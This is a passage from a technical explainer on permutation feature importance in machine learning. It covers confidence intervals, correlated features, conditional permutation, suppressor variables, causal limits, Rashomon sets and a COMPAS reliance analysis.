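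They also compared ten shuffles of 15,000 cases with one shuffle of 150,000, which takes the same number of predictions. The single large shuffle ranked the features more like a reference run on 1.5 million cases did, with rank correlations higher by 0.11 to 0.28. They therefore use one shuffle at that scale, and recommend three to five for smaller samples when more cases are not available. Their evidence is about the ranking of features, not the accuracy of any one feature's estimated importance, and the reference run used only one shuffle.

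*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) studies how shuffling and the choice of cases affect the importances. It uses simulated data and takes the formula that generated the data as the model, so training has no effect. It repeats the whole calculation 100 times for each setting and records how much the importances vary.

Published charts sometimes mix differences between shuffles with differences between models and their test cases. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) divides a small data set into five parts of about 17 cases, fits a new model for each part, and shuffles every feature 200 times per model. For each feature, its chart shows the spread of all 1,000 ratios of shuffled error to intact error, so a reader cannot separate the two kinds of difference. Only one feature had more than 97.5 percent of its ratios above 1. More shuffles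 would not narrow the spread, because each ratio comes from a single shuffle, so a feature can miss this cutoff even if its average importance is clearly positive.

### Intervals for one fitted model

If the question is about one particular model, such as one already in use at a hospital, the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of cases. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) estimate this uncertainty from the change in loss for each held-out case, which is the average loss over the shuffles minus the loss with the feature intact. The importance is the mean of these changes, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. A t-distribution then gives a confidence interval.

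In the six-case example, the model is right about each case in half of all shuffles. The average drop in the score is therefore 0.5 for each of the four cases it originally gets right and −0.5 for each of the two it gets wrong. The mean of these six drops is 0.167 and the standard error is 0.211, so the 95 percent interval runs from −0.38 to 0.71. More repetitions could not narrow this interval because it already uses the exact average over all shuffles.

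The method works only for scores that are averages over cases, which excludes AUC. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates, each an average over the cases in one class. An analyst can calculate the standard error of the drop in each rate separately and combine the two as in the 1,000-case example.

The bootstrap works for any score. The analyst stores the intact and shuffled predictions for every held-out case, draws cases at random with replacement until there are as many as before, and recalculates the drop. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the drop varies with the sample. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), on models of a type of solar cell, uses 20,000 resamples to estimate the uncertainty in the rise in error when inputs are removed. Depending on the test, it draws whole groups of duplicate devices, whole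 publications or whole institutions, because devices within a group are not independent. An analyst of flight delays would draw whole days for the same reason, since flights on the same day share the weather. The protocol reports variation between training runs separately.

*AICO* (2025) constructs a different kind of interval by sorting the individual changes in score and taking the limits from the sorted list. This interval contains the true value with exactly the stated probability, even in small samples and without assuming that the changes follow a bell curve. However, it describes the median change, whereas a permutation importance bar shows the mean. In the six-case example, the median difference is 0.5 and the mean is 0.167.

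### Intervals that include retraining

A claim about what models of this type generally rely on must also account for variation between fitted models. Molnar and colleagues recommend fitting the model about 15 times on different random parts of the data, computing importance on the left-out cases each time, and averaging the results.

The usual standard error of this average is too small, because the 15 training sets share many cases. Molnar and colleagues use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio:

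corrected variance of the average = (1/*m* + *n*₂/*n*₁) × variance of the *m* importances

*m* is the number of fits, *n*₁ the number of training cases and *n*₂ the number of test cases. With 15 fits, each trained on 63.2 percent of the cases, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals by repeating simulated analyses 10,000 times. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. For random forests with 100 cases and a linear relationship, the uncorrected intervals contained it only 39 percent of the time and the corrected ones 88 percent. For linear models with 1,000 cases and the same relationship, the figures were 21 and 60 percent. Both results are for training sets drawn without replacement. Drawing with replacement usually gave somewhat better results. Using far more than 20 fits made the intervals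 less reliable, because the formula counts each fit as new evidence even though all the fits use the same data.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), which deals with data whose missing values analysts have filled in, supports the same correction but acknowledges that real data often violate its assumptions.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) provides the corrected intervals in a package for the programming language R. The package warns users who request them with fewer than 10 random training samples. It also offers the uncorrected intervals for comparison, which Burk and colleagues describe as "not valid for inference".

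In one of their examples, the outcome depends on two of four features, x1 and x3. A third, x2, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. They fitted an ensemble of decision trees ten times and measured importance as the drop in R². The corrected 95 percent interval for the importance of x2 ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017, with a p-value of 0.004, while the importance of x1 was 1.62. The result for x2 is strong evidence that these models rely on it slightly, but not that it adds information beyond the other features.

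According to *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), when the training set is fixed, the permutation importance of an irrelevant feature that is correlated with relevant ones may not shrink to zero as the number of test cases grows. Tests that use this importance to identify relevant features will then produce false positives. The paper proposes conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values for the other features.

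Testing many features creates further false positives. If a model has 20 irrelevant features and the analyst tests each at the 5 percent level, one will pass on average. Burk and colleagues recommend the Holm correction when any false positive would be harmful. For exploratory work, they suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass.

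Analysts who fit several models can average the models' feature importances, or they can average the models' predictions and measure feature importance in the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares these strategies. In the paper's analysis, averaging importances reduces random variation but does not correct for each model predicting less well than the best possible one. The combined model predicts better, so its importances tend to be closer to those of the best possible model.

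Their argument requires a convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, for which the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average loss of the separate predictions. Balanced accuracy does not have this property. The benefit also varies between importance measures. The feature importances of a combined model do not describe any of the separate models, so this strategy is unsuitable for auditing a single model already in use.

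### Training data or held-out data

Dankers argues in *PFI* that whether to use training data or held-out data depends on the question being asked. Importance on the training data measures how much the model has learned to use a feature, including any chance patterns it has fitted, while importance on held-out data measures how much the feature helps with new cases.

For a classifier with one feature, the difference between the feature's importance on training data and on held-out data equals the amount of overfitting. Suppose balanced accuracy is 0.95 on the training data and 0.55 on the held-out data. Shuffling the feature lowers both scores to an expected 0.50, so the expected drops are 0.45 and 0.05. They differ by 0.40, as do the original scores.

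Dankers demonstrated the effect with simulated two-class data and four independent features, measuring importance as the ratio of the loss after shuffling a feature to the loss before. With a well-tuned model, the most important feature had a ratio of about 4 on the training data and 2.4 on held-out data. When Dankers deliberately overfitted the model, the ratios on the training data spread over a much wider range, while those on held-out data hardly changed. The order of the features stayed the same throughout, so a ranking may not reveal overfitting.

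When a model overfits, importances computed from the training data can be biased, especially for irrelevant features. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) reports this bias in a simulation with 100 cases, two relevant features and a growing number of irrelevant ones.

It can be reasonable to use the same data to train a model and to measure its reliance on a feature, as with a regression that has a few coefficients and thousands of cases. Fisher and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the estimated reliance that holds for all the models in a class at once, if the class is simple enough for the number of cases. For large forests and neural networks, held-out data are safer.

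Computing both importances takes little extra work, and the combination is informative:

| Training importance | Held-out importance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relies on the feature, and this helps with new cases |
| High | Near zero | The model has fitted a pattern that does not recur in new cases |
| Near zero | Near zero | The model makes little use of the feature, or its use of it does not affect the score |
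| Near zero | High | Chance, or a difference between the two sets of cases |

Most bars will be somewhat shorter on held-out data, because the model's score before shuffling is usually lower there. A feature is worth investigating if its bar shrinks much more than the others, and by more than sampling variation could explain. The analyst can refit the model without that feature and check whether performance improves on validation data, keeping the test data for the final score.

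A feature can influence a model's predictions and still have a held-out importance near zero. If the model has fitted noise in the feature, shuffling the feature may change many predictions, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong. Counting the changed predictions reveals this influence and requires no labels.

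## Features that carry the same information

A feature can also have a short bar because the model gets the same information from another feature. When features are correlated, the model may divide its reliance among them, which shortens their bars. But shuffling one of them creates cases that could not occur, and the model's errors on those cases often lengthen that feature's bar.

### Divided reliance

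Suppose a table has two identical columns with a variance of 1, and the label equals the value in both. One model predicts the label by copying the first column, and another averages the two. Both models predict every real case correctly, so testing them on real cases can't distinguish them.

Shuffling the first column makes the copying model predict a value from a random case. The expected squared difference between two independent values is twice their variance, so the squared error rises from 0 to 2. The first column therefore has an importance of 2, and the unused second column has an importance of 0. In the averaging model, the shuffled value makes up only half of the prediction. This halves the error and quarters the squared error, so each column has an importance of 0.5.

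Both results follow from a formula for linear regression with squared error, which Hooker and Mentch prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019):

average importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature

Because the formula squares the coefficient, splitting a signal among several columns shrinks the total as well as each share. The two bars of 0.5 add up to 1, while a single column would have a bar of 2. With ten identical columns and equal coefficients, each bar is 0.02 and the total is 0.2. Bars for identical columns can also be too long. A model that multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by −2 also predicts the label perfectly, but its bars are 18 and 8.

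When importance is measured as the drop in balanced accuracy, features that carry the same information can all have an importance of zero. Suppose a classifier has three identical yes-or-no columns and predicts the class that at least two of them indicate. After one column is shuffled, the other two still agree, so no prediction changes. Each column's importance is therefore exactly zero, even if these are the classifier's only features and its balanced accuracy is 0.85.

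Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that an explanation should not depend on such duplication. If a model has the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, merging the two columns should leave the explanation unchanged. Permutation importance does not meet this requirement, since merging the columns in the averaging model would raise the measured importance from 0.5 to 2.

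### Cases that could not occur

Shuffling a column breaks its relationship with the other features. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, the features include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and its prediction depends on how the algorithm happens to behave where it had no data.

Since 2007, several simulation studies had reported that random forests give correlated features too much importance. Hooker and Mentch proposed that extrapolation was the cause. In one demonstration, they generated 200 cases with two features that ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.9. The label was the first feature plus a little noise, so the second had no effect of its own. They trained a forest on these cases and repeated the process 100 times.

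The real cases lie in a narrow diagonal band, where both features are low or both are high. Shuffling the second feature spreads the cases over the whole square, including the corners where one feature is high and the other is low. In those corners, a tree that split on the first feature gives the prediction it learned at one end of the band, and a tree that split on the second gives the prediction it learned at the other end. The shuffle therefore changes many predictions, and the second feature appears important to the forest even though it has no effect on the label.

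A larger simulation compared linear regression, random forests and neural networks. The label was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, and the models were trained on 2,000 cases. The first five features had a coefficient of 1. When the features were independent, all three types of model ranked them in the same order. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order. The inflation therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

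Hooker and Mentch varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In large samples, the inflation in importance disappeared when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong.

The forest in the two-feature example uses the second feature as a stand-in for the first, so the second feature's bar partly reflects the forest's actual reliance on it. But much of the bar's length comes from cases that will never occur in practice.

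When a model relies on two features that carry the same information, shuffling one can make its importance bar too short, because the other still supplies much of that information. Shuffling can also make the bar too long, because it can create unrealistic combinations of values on which the model makes errors it would not make on real cases. Both problems can affect the same bar, and its length does not show which is larger.

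Hooker and Mentch concluded that analysts should stop using unrestricted permutation when features depend on one another. The title of their 2021 revision, written with Siyu Zhou, says that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model predicts either the feature from the other features or the label without using the feature.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues introduced for random forests in 2008, uses the first kind of extra model. It uses each tree's split points to sort cases into bins with similar values of the correlated features, then shuffles the feature's values only within each bin. For example, pregnancy values would be shuffled only among women.

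Another way is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. Suppose a regression on the other features predicts a 10-minute walk from security for a flight, and the actual walk is 12 minutes, a difference, or residual, of 2 minutes. If shuffling gives this flight another flight's residual of −3 minutes, its new walk is 7 minutes. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a version that draws the residuals at random with replacement. The method is exact only if the residuals are independent of the other features, which is true of normally distributed data but not of data in general.

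For a linear model with two correlated features, each with a variance of 1, the result is:

conditional importance = 2 × coefficient² × (1 − correlation²)

A feature with a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with another feature has a conditional importance of 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary permutation. An independent feature with half the coefficient would rank higher, with a conditional importance of 0.5. Two identical columns both have a conditional importance of zero, because each is fully predictable from the other. Conditional importance therefore measures how much the model gains from what a feature adds to the others, not how much the model relies on the feature overall.

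The main difficulty is estimating how the features depend on one another. Burk and colleagues include several methods for this in their R package. One is fast but assumes that the features are normally distributed and works only for continuous features. Others use trees or forests and can also handle categorical features, but the forest-based method takes more computation. When many features are correlated, bins have to be wide to contain enough cases, so shuffling within them can still create unrealistic combinations.

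In a variant called relative feature importance, the analyst chooses which features to hold fixed. The result is ordinary permutation importance if no features are held fixed, and conditional importance if all the others are. For example, an analyst of flight delays could hold only the weather fixed to find out how much the walking time improves the model's predictions beyond what it conveys about the weather.

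### Groups, clusters and refitting

Shuffling correlated features together measures their combined importance, regardless of how the model divides its reliance among them. The analyst applies the same random order to every column in the group, so each case receives all of the group's values from one other case. For the two identical columns, the combined importance is 2 whether the model copies one column or averages both. Shuffling them together also prevents impossible combinations of values within the group, though not between the group and the remaining features.

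Shuffling a group of features together takes no more predictions than shuffling one feature, but the analyst has to choose the groups, and the group's bar does not show how much each member contributes. The analyst also cannot calculate the group's importance from the members' separate bars. In a linear model, the group's importance depends on the variance of the members' combined contribution, which depends in turn on the correlation between them.

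The problem returns when groups duplicate each other, as Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) show in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*. They simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. The first group contained noisy copies of one hidden variable, and the second was an almost exact copy of the first. The third contained noisy copies of a second, independent hidden variable. The label was twice the first hidden variable plus the second, with a little noise. They used a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

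| Group | Rise in error after shuffling the group | Rise in error after refitting without it | Fall in error from using it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second (near copy of the first) | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The first hidden variable accounts for four times as much of the variation in the label as the second, but a reader who saw only the refitting column would conclude that only the third group mattered. The model can do without either one of the first two groups, but its predictions would be much worse if both were left out. Analysts who use refitting should therefore also try leaving out correlated features together.

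For a linear model, refitting without a feature gives half the importance that conditional permutation gives, so the two methods rank features in the same order. For other models, conditional permutation measures how much the existing model relies on the feature, while refitting measures how well the training algorithm can do without it. Refitting never requires predictions for impossible cases, but it takes a lot of computation. With 20 features and 10 splits of the data, it requires 200 fits in addition to the 10 full models.

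Hooker and Mentch also tried a variant that shuffles the feature in the training data and then refits the model, which removes the feature's information but keeps the number of columns the same. They applied it to a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the forest's ordinary permutation measure and low under the refitting one. Other features, such as the month, probably carry much of the same information. An analyst who used the ordinary ranking to choose features might have kept temperature instead of the year, which ranked higher after refitting.

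A simpler approach is to cluster the features by correlation, keep one from each cluster, and fit a new model. If one of the two identical columns is dropped, the other has an importance of 2. But this result describes the new model, which may predict less well if the discarded features were not exact copies. The choice of which feature to keep can also be arbitrary. Au and colleagues drew 100 random subsamples of their data and, on each one, ran a procedure that adds the most useful group of features at every step. It picked one group first 46 times and its near copy first 54 times. A chart should therefore list all the features in each cluster, since a different one could easily have been kept.

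### Testing a forest for extrapolation

Conditional permutation and refitting take a lot of computation, so it helps to know when they are necessary. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for this in random forests. Each tree sorts a case into a final group, called a leaf, and predicts from the training cases in that leaf. If those training cases are far from the shuffled case, the forest is extrapolating. The test measures their average distance from the shuffled case across all the trees.

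Even an independent feature produces some distance when it is shuffled. To find out how much is normal, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the data before training. For each case, they compare the distance after shuffling a real feature with the distance after shuffling the random column. They then randomly swap the two distances within each case and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as extreme as the original one.

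They tried the test on simulated data sets of 500 cases and eight features, with ten data sets for each design and 25 shuffles of each feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also worked for two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated even though each nearly determines the other. With a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and ordinary importance was only slightly higher than conditional importance.

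In another design, six of the eight features belonged to two correlated blocks. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. The test gave low p-values for all six correlated features.

In a linear model with a correlation of 0.75, ordinary importance is 2.3 times conditional importance even if the model extrapolates perfectly. It is therefore questionable to treat conditional importance as the truth and any excess of ordinary importance over it as inflation, as Foote and Krizanc do. A low p-value is evidence that shuffled cases are far from the training data, but not that the model predicts badly there.

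The test also works poorly with many features, because the distances between cases then become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of correlated features rose as the number of features increased from 10 to 250. To avoid this, Foote and Krizanc combine the features into a few components, each a weighted sum of a limited number of features. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test cases.

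### Importance from small changes

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to conditional permutation because it can underestimate the importance of correlated features, which they consider as serious a problem as extrapolation. They argue that if a model multiplies a feature by 1, the feature's importance should not fall to zero just because another feature resembles it.

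Their alternative builds on accumulated local effects, a method for plotting how predictions change with a feature. It divides the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of cases. For each case, it moves the feature's value from the lower to the upper end of its interval, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. Adding up these changes across the intervals gives a set of curves, and the feature's importance is the variance of these curves. Each move is small, so the altered cases stay close to real ones.

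In one simulation, Zhu and Apley trained neural networks on 100 data sets of 200 cases each. The two features were nearly identical and should have had about the same importance. The results below are square roots of the importances, which puts them in the same units as the predictions.

| Measure | First feature, mean (standard deviation) | Second feature, mean (standard deviation) | Data set with the largest difference |
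|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |

The averages were reasonable for both measures, but a single analysis with ordinary permutation could be badly wrong. Zhu and Apley think extrapolation is the likely reason.

Another simulation had 10,000 cases and four features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. A neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest all predicted about equally well. The first two features should have had the same importance, and the third should have had less. The new measure gave this order for all three models. Ordinary permutation gave it for the neural network, but for the forest it ranked the third feature above the second. The second feature's importance was lower in the forest than in the neural network, so extrapolation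 does not always increase a feature's measured importance.

The new measure was also faster. It took at most about 3 seconds per feature in the larger examples, while 50 shuffles took between 10 seconds and a minute.

But it does not solve the problem of divided reliance. If a model copies one of the two identical columns, that column has an importance of 1, whereas if a model averages them, each has an importance of 0.25. The method also measures changes in predictions without using the labels, so it cannot show how much a score such as balanced accuracy depends on a feature.

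### Restricted permutation

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, disagree with Zhu and Apley and try to improve conditional permutation. Shuffling residuals can still create impossible values, such as a negative walking time, so they replace each value with a normal score that depends only on its rank among the cases. They shuffle the residuals of these scores and convert the results back to the original scale, which keeps every value within the range of the data.

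They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that a suitable rescaling of each feature would make them jointly normal. Their second proposal applies the same conversion to knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve the relationships among them. The third is a pair of indices based on accumulated local effects.

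Borgonovo and colleagues tested all three on the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and Mentch, with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. By their definition, the true importance of each of the first two features is 0.1667 when all features are independent and 0.0332 when those two have a correlation of 0.9. Both kinds of restricted permutation came close to the lower value for linear regression and neural networks, and varied more for forests. One of the indices based on local effects was far from the true values. The other gave the correlated pair the same importance as independent features with the same coefficient, which is what Zhu and Apley would want.

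They also predicted house values in Boston from 13 features of 506 areas. One of their models, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, had an R² of about 0.92 on test data, but shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220. House values have a variance of 84, so predicting the average value for every area would have been far more accurate than using the model with that feature shuffled. With restricted permutation, the feature's importance fell to 0.72.

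With knockoffs, however, it was still 54. Both methods are meant to measure the same quantity, and nobody knows its true value for real data. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the features that may not hold for these data. The type of model also mattered, since restricting the shuffles made much less difference for a random forest trained on the same data.

### The question behind each variant

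The variants disagree partly because they answer different questions. The table applies each of them to the two identical columns.

| Variant | Question | Model that copies one column | Model that averages both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | How much worse does this model predict if the feature's values are mixed up? | 2 and 0 | 0.5 each |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model gain from what the feature adds to the others? | 0 each | 0 each |
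| Shuffling the group | How much does this model rely on the information in the whole group? | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair |
| Keeping one per cluster | How much does a simpler model rely on the remaining feature? | 2 | 2 |
| Refitting without the feature | How much worse would a newly trained model be without it? | 0 each | 0 each |
| Accumulated local effects | How much do predictions vary as the feature changes within realistic limits? | 1 and 0 | 0.25 each |

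Refitting the model without a measurement is the right method for a hospital that wants to stop collecting it. To find out what a model already in use relies on, an analyst can shuffle correlated features as a group and show their separate bars next to the group's bar. Conditional permutation can find features that add information the others lack. The caption should name the variant used, because a bar of zero can mean either that the model ignores a feature or that another feature could replace it.

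### Replacing activations inside a neural network

Activation patching, a method for studying the internal workings of neural networks, has a similar problem. Researchers replace some of a network's internal values, called activations, with those from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower change the answer to "Paris", they carry the information that distinguishes the two sentences. But the network may now have a mixture of old and new activations that no real input produces.

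Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove for a simple case that combining values from different inputs can give a combination that no input produces. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. If one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), combining the first value from the first input with the second value from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough replacements, this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any combination of values is possible.

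Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations with three methods in common use. These can be harmless if the difference does not affect later parts of the network. They can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and so appear to confirm a false explanation. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) works more like the test for random forests. It flags activations that are unusually far from those in normal runs, and warns the user if too many of them also have a large effect on the output.

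## Why the drop measures reliance and not cause

Permutation importance is an experiment on a model. The result, which Fisher and colleagues describe as a causal effect, is an effect on the model's performance. The labels record past events, so shuffling a feature cannot change them. If a shuffle assigns a flight a longer walk from security, the model's prediction may change, but the flight's actual delay does not.

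A causal effect in the world is a change in the outcome that would follow if somebody changed the feature itself. Raskutti and colleagues write this with the "do" notation of causal inference. A feature *X* has no causal effect on an outcome *Y* if:

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x′*)) for all values *x* and *x′*

If someone set *X* to *x* in every case, the distribution of the outcome *Y* could differ from P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), the distribution among the cases where *X* happened to equal *x*, because those cases may be unusual in other ways. A model trained on recorded data learns only from the second distribution.

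### Proxies, consequences and unused causes

A feature can have a long bar even if it is only a proxy, meaning that it stands in for something else. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI means explainable artificial intelligence) mentions watermarks in images as an example. Suppose 80 percent of horse photographs and 10 percent of other photographs have a watermark, and a classifier answers "horse" whenever it finds one. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85. Shuffling the watermarks among the photographs lowers this to an expected 0.50, so the watermark has a bar of 0.35.

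Adding the watermark to a picture of a car would change the prediction without putting a horse in the picture. The bar is still a useful warning, because the classifier would do no better than guessing on photographs without watermarks.

An important feature can also be a consequence of the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test, against their doctor's instructions. Fifteen percent of them have diabetes, and their blood glucose follows this formula:

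glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates at breakfast + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake is unrelated to diabetes and has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

The most accurate classifier subtracts 0.4 × carbohydrates from glucose and predicts diabetes if the result is above about 109. Its balanced accuracy is 0.967. Shuffling glucose lowers this to 0.50, so glucose has an importance of 0.467. But in this example diabetes raises glucose, and glucose has no effect on diabetes, so lowering a patient's glucose reading would not cure the disease.

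A real cause can also have zero importance. In an example by Raskutti and colleagues, one variable determines a second, which determines the outcome. Once a model has the second variable, the first adds nothing. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and a model has each patient's blood pressure during treatment. The model can make its predictions without the drug column. If it does, shuffling that column changes no predictions, so the drug's importance is zero, but doctors who stopped prescribing it for that reason would cause strokes.

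### Suppressor variables

Carbohydrate intake is unrelated to diabetes in the breakfast example, but it has a clearly positive importance. Shuffling it lowers balanced accuracy from 0.967 to 0.869, a drop of 0.098. The classifier uses carbohydrate intake to subtract the part of a patient's glucose that came from breakfast, so after the shuffle it subtracts an amount based on another patient's breakfast.

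A feature that helps a model by removing noise from another feature is a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues reduce the idea to two features. The label *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus a distractor η, and the second is the distractor alone:

*x*₁ = *z* + η

*x*₂ = η

The second feature has no relation to the label, so a classifier that used only this feature would do no better than chance. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a model that subtracts the second feature from the first is always right. The four cases below are invented.

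| Label | Distractor | First feature | Second feature | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The model predicts the sign of the last column and gets all four cases right. If the analyst shuffles the second feature, the model still always gets the top and bottom cases right, but it gets each of the middle two right in only half of all shuffles. The expected balanced accuracy is 0.75, a drop of 0.25. Shuffling the first feature lowers balanced accuracy to 0.50. The bar for the feature unrelated to the label is therefore half as long as the bar for the feature that contains the signal.

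Wilming and colleagues also analyze a more general version, in which each feature has its own noise. The noise in the two features has a correlation of *c*, and its standard deviation in the first feature is *s*₁. For the best possible classifier, with squared error as the loss, they find:

importance of the first feature = 2α + 2α²*c*²*s*₁²

importance of the suppressor = 2α²*c*²*s*₁²

Here α is the classifier's weight on the first feature. The suppressor's importance is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the importance is about 1.91 for the first feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. The first feature's importance also includes the suppressor's term. If the noise in both features grows by the same factor, this shared term dominates and the two importance bars become almost equally long.

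Wilming and colleagues found that several other popular explanation methods also gave the suppressor some importance. They consider this a fault, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. As a measure of reliance, however, the suppressor's bar is correct, since the model does predict worse with the wrong values. The bar does not show that breakfast affects the risk of diabetes, or even that people with diabetes eat a different breakfast.

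Checking whether a feature on its own is associated with the label is useful for finding suppressors but not conclusive. Raskutti and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and recording whether they differ. Neither coin alone is associated with the result, but turning over either one always changes it. A feature with a long bar and no raw association may therefore be a suppressor or a cause whose effect depends on another feature.

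The analyst has to know how the data arose to tell these apart. Martin and Haufe use this knowledge to modify Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over different sets of the other features. Their version requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and they note that observational data alone are generally not enough to construct one. It gives carbohydrate intake zero importance, but glucose keeps its importance despite being a consequence of diabetes, so even the modified values do not measure a feature's effect on the outcome.

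### Equally accurate models with different reliance

Equally accurate models can have different bars when features are correlated, as in the example of the two identical columns. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) shows that this can also happen with uncorrelated features.

Suppose the features of a linear regression are uncorrelated. One of them has a variance of 1 and a best coefficient of 1, and the lowest possible squared error is 1. If the analyst accepts any model with an error of up to 1.1, this feature's coefficient can range from 0.68 to 1.32. Its importance, measured as the rise in squared error, can then range from 1.37 to 2.63.

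Dong and Rudin calculate the importance of every feature in every good model and plot the results for two features at a time. If the points slope downward, models that rely less on one feature rely more on the other.

Fisher and colleagues call the collection of good models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear regressions, a reference model, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the range of reliance within this set:

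model class reliance = [lowest reliance of any model in the set, highest reliance of any model in the set]

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and analysts can discard it with little loss of predictive performance. Every good model in the class relies on the feature if the lower end is high.

The range can change a great deal from sample to sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from a data set of 124 cases, and the number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. For one feature, one sample gave a range of −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so some good models did not need the feature. Another sample gave 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore report the whole distribution of importances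 across all the good models in all the samples.

This deals with the choice of model and sample, but not with cause. In the breakfast example, every model that predicts better than chance has to rely on glucose.

### How much a recidivism score relies on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics worry that it relies on race through proxies. The researchers could not inspect the tool, so they trained their own models to predict its scores.

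The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent recidivism. One group of features was race and sex, and the other was age, the number of prior convictions, and whether the current charge was a felony. The reference model was a flexible regression trained on 500 defendants, and the other 2,873 were used to measure reliance. A model counted as good if its squared error was no more than about 10 percent above the reference model's.

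All the figures below are ratios of squared errors, so 1 means no reliance.

| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior convictions and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after refitting without the group ÷ error with it | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95 percent bootstrap interval for that range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

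Shuffling race and sex raised the reference model's error by 9 percent, and could raise the error of any good model in the class by at most 56 percent. Refitting without them slightly improved the predictions. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in COMPAS scores, and a smaller role than the other three features.

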